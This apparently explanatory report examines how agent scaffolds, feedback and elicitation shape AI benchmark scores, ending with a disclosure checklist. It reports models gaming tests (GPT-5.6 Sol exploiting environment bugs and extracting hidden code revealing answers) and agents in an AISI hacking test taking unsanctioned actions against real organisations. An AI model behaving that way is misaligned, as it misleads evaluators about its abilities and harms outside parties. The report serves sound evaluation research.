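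Such feedback is realistic when the agent's user could check the results too. Programmers can run tests, mathematicians can have software check a formal proof, and hackers can usually tell whether they got in. The feedback is therefore reasonable in many hacking tests, including the AISI tests described above, which all used it. It is much less realistic for expert questions, because someone who could reliably mark the answers would have little need for the agent. Even in programming, a benchmark's tests may be better than the ones a user has for a new problem.

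The results without feedback also overstate success, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was right, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. To estimate what a user would receive, evaluators should score the final answer.

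### Scores that are too high

Work meant to prevent a low score can make the score too high if it tunes the agent to the test tasks. To avoid this, METR generally limits fixes during the final scoring to ones that would work on almost any task. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, METR recommends also trying a less tuned version to see whether the tuning has made the agent worse at unfamiliar tasks.

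A model may also have memorised the answers during training. A surprisingly high score isn't enough to prove this, so METR looks for more specific evidence, such as the model quoting long passages from a published solution, or writing a working program in one go when the task normally takes several rounds of debugging. If memorisation has significantly raised the score, evaluators should exclude the task and recalculate the result.

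Sometimes an agent's work passes automated scoring but isn't good enough to use. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

Cheating can make a score almost impossible to interpret. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

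METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how it treated these runs. When it counted them as failures, as it normally does, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust, and measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

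None of the three methods is satisfactory. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. Evaluators could therefore fix the bug, state the rules more clearly and run the task again.

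METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, so the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own results.

Finding the cheating also takes work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses language models for this because its staff couldn't read every transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

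### The hazard of realistic tools

Giving an agent the tools a real attacker would have makes a test more informative, but it also lets the agent affect the world outside the test. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking test with open internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

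## Judging how much of a score is due to the scaffold

A model might have scored differently in another scaffold, however carefully evaluators built the one they used. In 2024, METR made an early attempt to measure how much by running a series of agents on 195 tasks that it hadn't used in development, ranging from repairing servers to answering hard science questions. In METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks, and the version released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts and a way to choose among candidate actions, which raised the score from 30% to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

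METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. The numbers are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so it may have overstated the gain from OpenAI's training. It may also have understated what further work could achieve, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface.

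It is much easier to lower a score by changing the scaffold than to raise it. With the same model, two off-the-shelf scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold.

### Large and small effects in newer studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much the scaffold changes an agent's score. Some of the largest differences appear in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which used questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning, and on the public leaderboard described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found differences of around 10 points. METR found no clear difference between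 commercial scaffolds and its own, and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found small differences on Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks.

| Source | What it compared | Difference within one model |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, as cited by Zhang and colleagues | A general-purpose scaffold and SWE-Agent, on a short version of SWE-bench Verified | 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, nearly 48 for o4-mini |
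| Starace | ReAct and two scaffolds that plan first; five models, 86 harder GAIA questions, three attempts each | 6 points (GPT-5.5) to 28 points (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Epoch AI | Different scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5, up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three scaffolds of increasing complexity; three models, 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, two runs each | 8.5 to 13 points |
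| Vats and Golev | Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK; two models, 50 tasks, one run each | 0 to 8 points |
| METR | Claude Code against ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5; Codex against Triframe for GPT-5 | No significant difference in time horizon |

METR's comparison tests the suspicion that evaluators' homemade scaffolds hold models back. Anthropic and OpenAI optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, while METR's two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, are general. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. METR resampled its results many times to see how far chance might explain them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million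 to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

METR acknowledges that its adaptations of the two products were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in it. The products are also designed for a person to check in occasionally. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although no user was present.

Scaffolds with similar scores can differ in other ways. Vats and Golev saw OpenHands-SDK accept a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 runs, and never saw this with the other two scaffolds. They also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though I would be wary of using that number to choose a scaffold by cost.

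Goose's total is roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low to include the history that a scaffold resends at every step. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which report tokens the same way, differ by less than a factor of two.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which scaffolds each study compared. METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. The 34-point gaps on the leaderboard are between SWE-Agent, which was built for editing code, and a general-purpose scaffold. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left retries, checking and context compression out of their weakest scaffold. Replacing a poor scaffold with a sound one can therefore add tens of points, but switching between sound scaffolds often adds little.

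Sound scaffolds can still give the same model different scores. With the same tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder GAIA questions in a scaffold that had it write a full plan before acting, and 75.2% in one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret. The model scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, but ReAct had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two planning scaffolds gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so the tools may have mattered more than how the scaffold organised the work. The 28-point gap also excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault that mostly affected the planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Starace also switched off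 the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have made scaffolds that prompt the model to plan more valuable.

Context handling can matter even more than tools, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, scores were 3.5 to 7 points higher with the middle scaffold than with the weakest. The middle scaffold added compressed context, simpler tool descriptions and retries all at once, so it is unclear how much context handling contributed.

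The type of task doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, since SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks are both largely software work but gave different results. It is also hard to guess which scaffold will suit a task. Starace predicted that planning first would help with questions that involve reading files, but the prediction held in only one of ten comparisons, and it no longer held there after Starace excluded the crashed runs.

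Small samples also make a scaffold's effect harder to measure. Vats and Golev's largest gap, 8 points, has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18, so their study can't rule out an effect as large as the one Epoch AI reported. Their breakdown of failures implies slightly different pass rates, with a largest gap of 10 points. With 50 tasks, their intervals extend about 10 points either side of the estimate. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, an evaluator would need about 200 similar tasks to get within 5 points, and about 800 to get within 2.5.

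Chance can also exaggerate the scaffold's effect. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among several scaffolds can't be negative, so random variation will usually make it greater than zero even if the scaffolds are equally good.

### Whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds

Epoch AI writes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Starace expected the same and registered that prediction before collecting data. On the easier GAIA questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's models once crashed runs were excluded. The gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6, and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the scaffold mattered most for the strongest model.

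One possible explanation is that a scaffold matters most when a task is near the limit of what the model can do. Opus already answered 83% of the easier questions in ReAct, which left little room for improvement. But GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points on the harder questions, so model strength and task difficulty can't fully explain the gaps.

The model's maker seems to matter too. The planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models browsed the web better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. Even within one family, results don't carry over reliably. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, the scaffold on which Starace had modelled the planner-actor-rater one. Evaluators should therefore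 recheck their choice of scaffold for each new model, including the strongest.

### Criticisms of current practice

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks can't support comparisons between models unless evaluators disclose the scaffold. Their experiment gave these success rates, in percent:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
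| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model comes first in each column. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, the variance of a model's scores across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance of a scaffold's scores across models. That ratio depends heavily on their selection, because they chose models with similar leaderboard scores and scaffolds that differed widely. They don't claim it holds generally. They also count six reversals in the ranking of pairs of models, but three of these depend on a half-point lead, which is one attempt in 200. Starace cites a larger study by Ndzomga, of 33 scaffolds, in which rankings stayed stable although scores became hard to predict.

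It is uncertain how often a scaffold changes a ranking, and readers can't investigate this without knowing which scaffold produced each score. Developers may reasonably object that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. In those cases, an outside reviewer can check the details and publicly confirm them.

Evaluators also put more work into some models than others. In 2024 METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and transferred them to GPT-3.5, which it acknowledged may have exaggerated the gap between the two. According to Starace, METR later spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, which is fair for judging whether a model has at least a certain ability but less so for comparing models, because some bounds will be closer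 to the truth than others. METR's finding about Claude Code and Codex suggests that the distortion may be modest for recent models, but evaluators should still report how much time they spent on each model.

Outside evaluators have often had little time. In September 2024, METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1-preview. A little work on the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR couldn't put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities. METR staff later explained that they had defined spurious failures broadly, including problems they didn't expect to be easy to fix.

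Access has improved in some respects. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex. The guide could prevent many failures caused by an unfamiliar tool format. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. Readers need to know about such conditions, but according to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports leave out the level and type of access.

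Cost limits how many scaffolds anyone can try. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and they skipped one model on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Smaller checks are affordable. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two scaffolds. With 50 tasks, that takes 200 runs, which would cost about $370 at the average cost per run in Kapoor and colleagues' study, or about $2,000 at the $10 average for AISI's long hacking runs. A test of this size would miss a difference of a few points but would probably catch a badly broken scaffold.

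Reading transcripts is another check that takes fairly little effort. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search theirs and found that one benchmark's official scaffold contained actual test examples. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard them.

### Developers' claims of low capability

The most serious criticism is of AI companies that cite low scores as evidence that a model is safe to release. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argues that companies test their models in weak setups and publish too little for outsiders to judge how weak the setups are. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain why. When other researchers repeated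 some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked and acknowledges that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its tests didn't justify it. Stein-Perlman also mentions that Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. The higher score assumes that users can recognise a successful attempt.

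A more systematic check supports the complaint about disclosure. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) assessed reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard called STREAM. These were among the most detailed reports available, but none gave full details of elicitation for any chemical or biological benchmark, and none stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's abilities. Reed and colleagues invited the companies to dispute the assessments before publication. Their findings and Stein-Perlman's are both about reports from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer reports may be better.

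A developer can defend a low score without perfect elicitation. METR's example protocol suggests adding a safety margin for abilities that later work might bring out, so a score far below the danger threshold can be reassuring even if the scaffold was mediocre. A developer that wants to keep its scaffold secret can run the model in a strong public scaffold as well and publish both scores. If the secret scaffold scores lower, the developer has more elicitation work to do.

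### What a report should disclose

STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but most of its questions about elicitation apply to any agent test. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold in more detail, and Vats and Golev recommend reporting tokens and waiting time as well as success rates. Drawing on these proposals and the problems described above, a report should state:

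- **Purpose:** whether the score is meant to compare models, describe a product or estimate the most a model can do.
- **Model:** the exact version, its reasoning setting and any safeguards that were active.
- **Scaffold:** its name and version, prompts and tools, how it handles long histories, and when it retries or stops.
- **Budget:** the limits on tokens, time and steps, the number of attempts, any feedback on answers, and the cost per solved task.
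- **Elicitation:** what the evaluators tried, what failed, how long they spent on each model, and which tasks they used for development.
- **Alternative setups:** the score in at least one other competent scaffold, or a reason for not testing one.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of tasks and runs, with confidence intervals.
- **Failures:** how many runs involved crashes, refusals or cheating, and how the evaluators counted them.
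- **Access:** how long outside evaluators had the model, what they could see and change, which facts they took from the developer, and who could block publication.
- **Conclusion:** for a claim of low capability, the result that would have changed the evaluators' minds and the margin they left for better elicitation.
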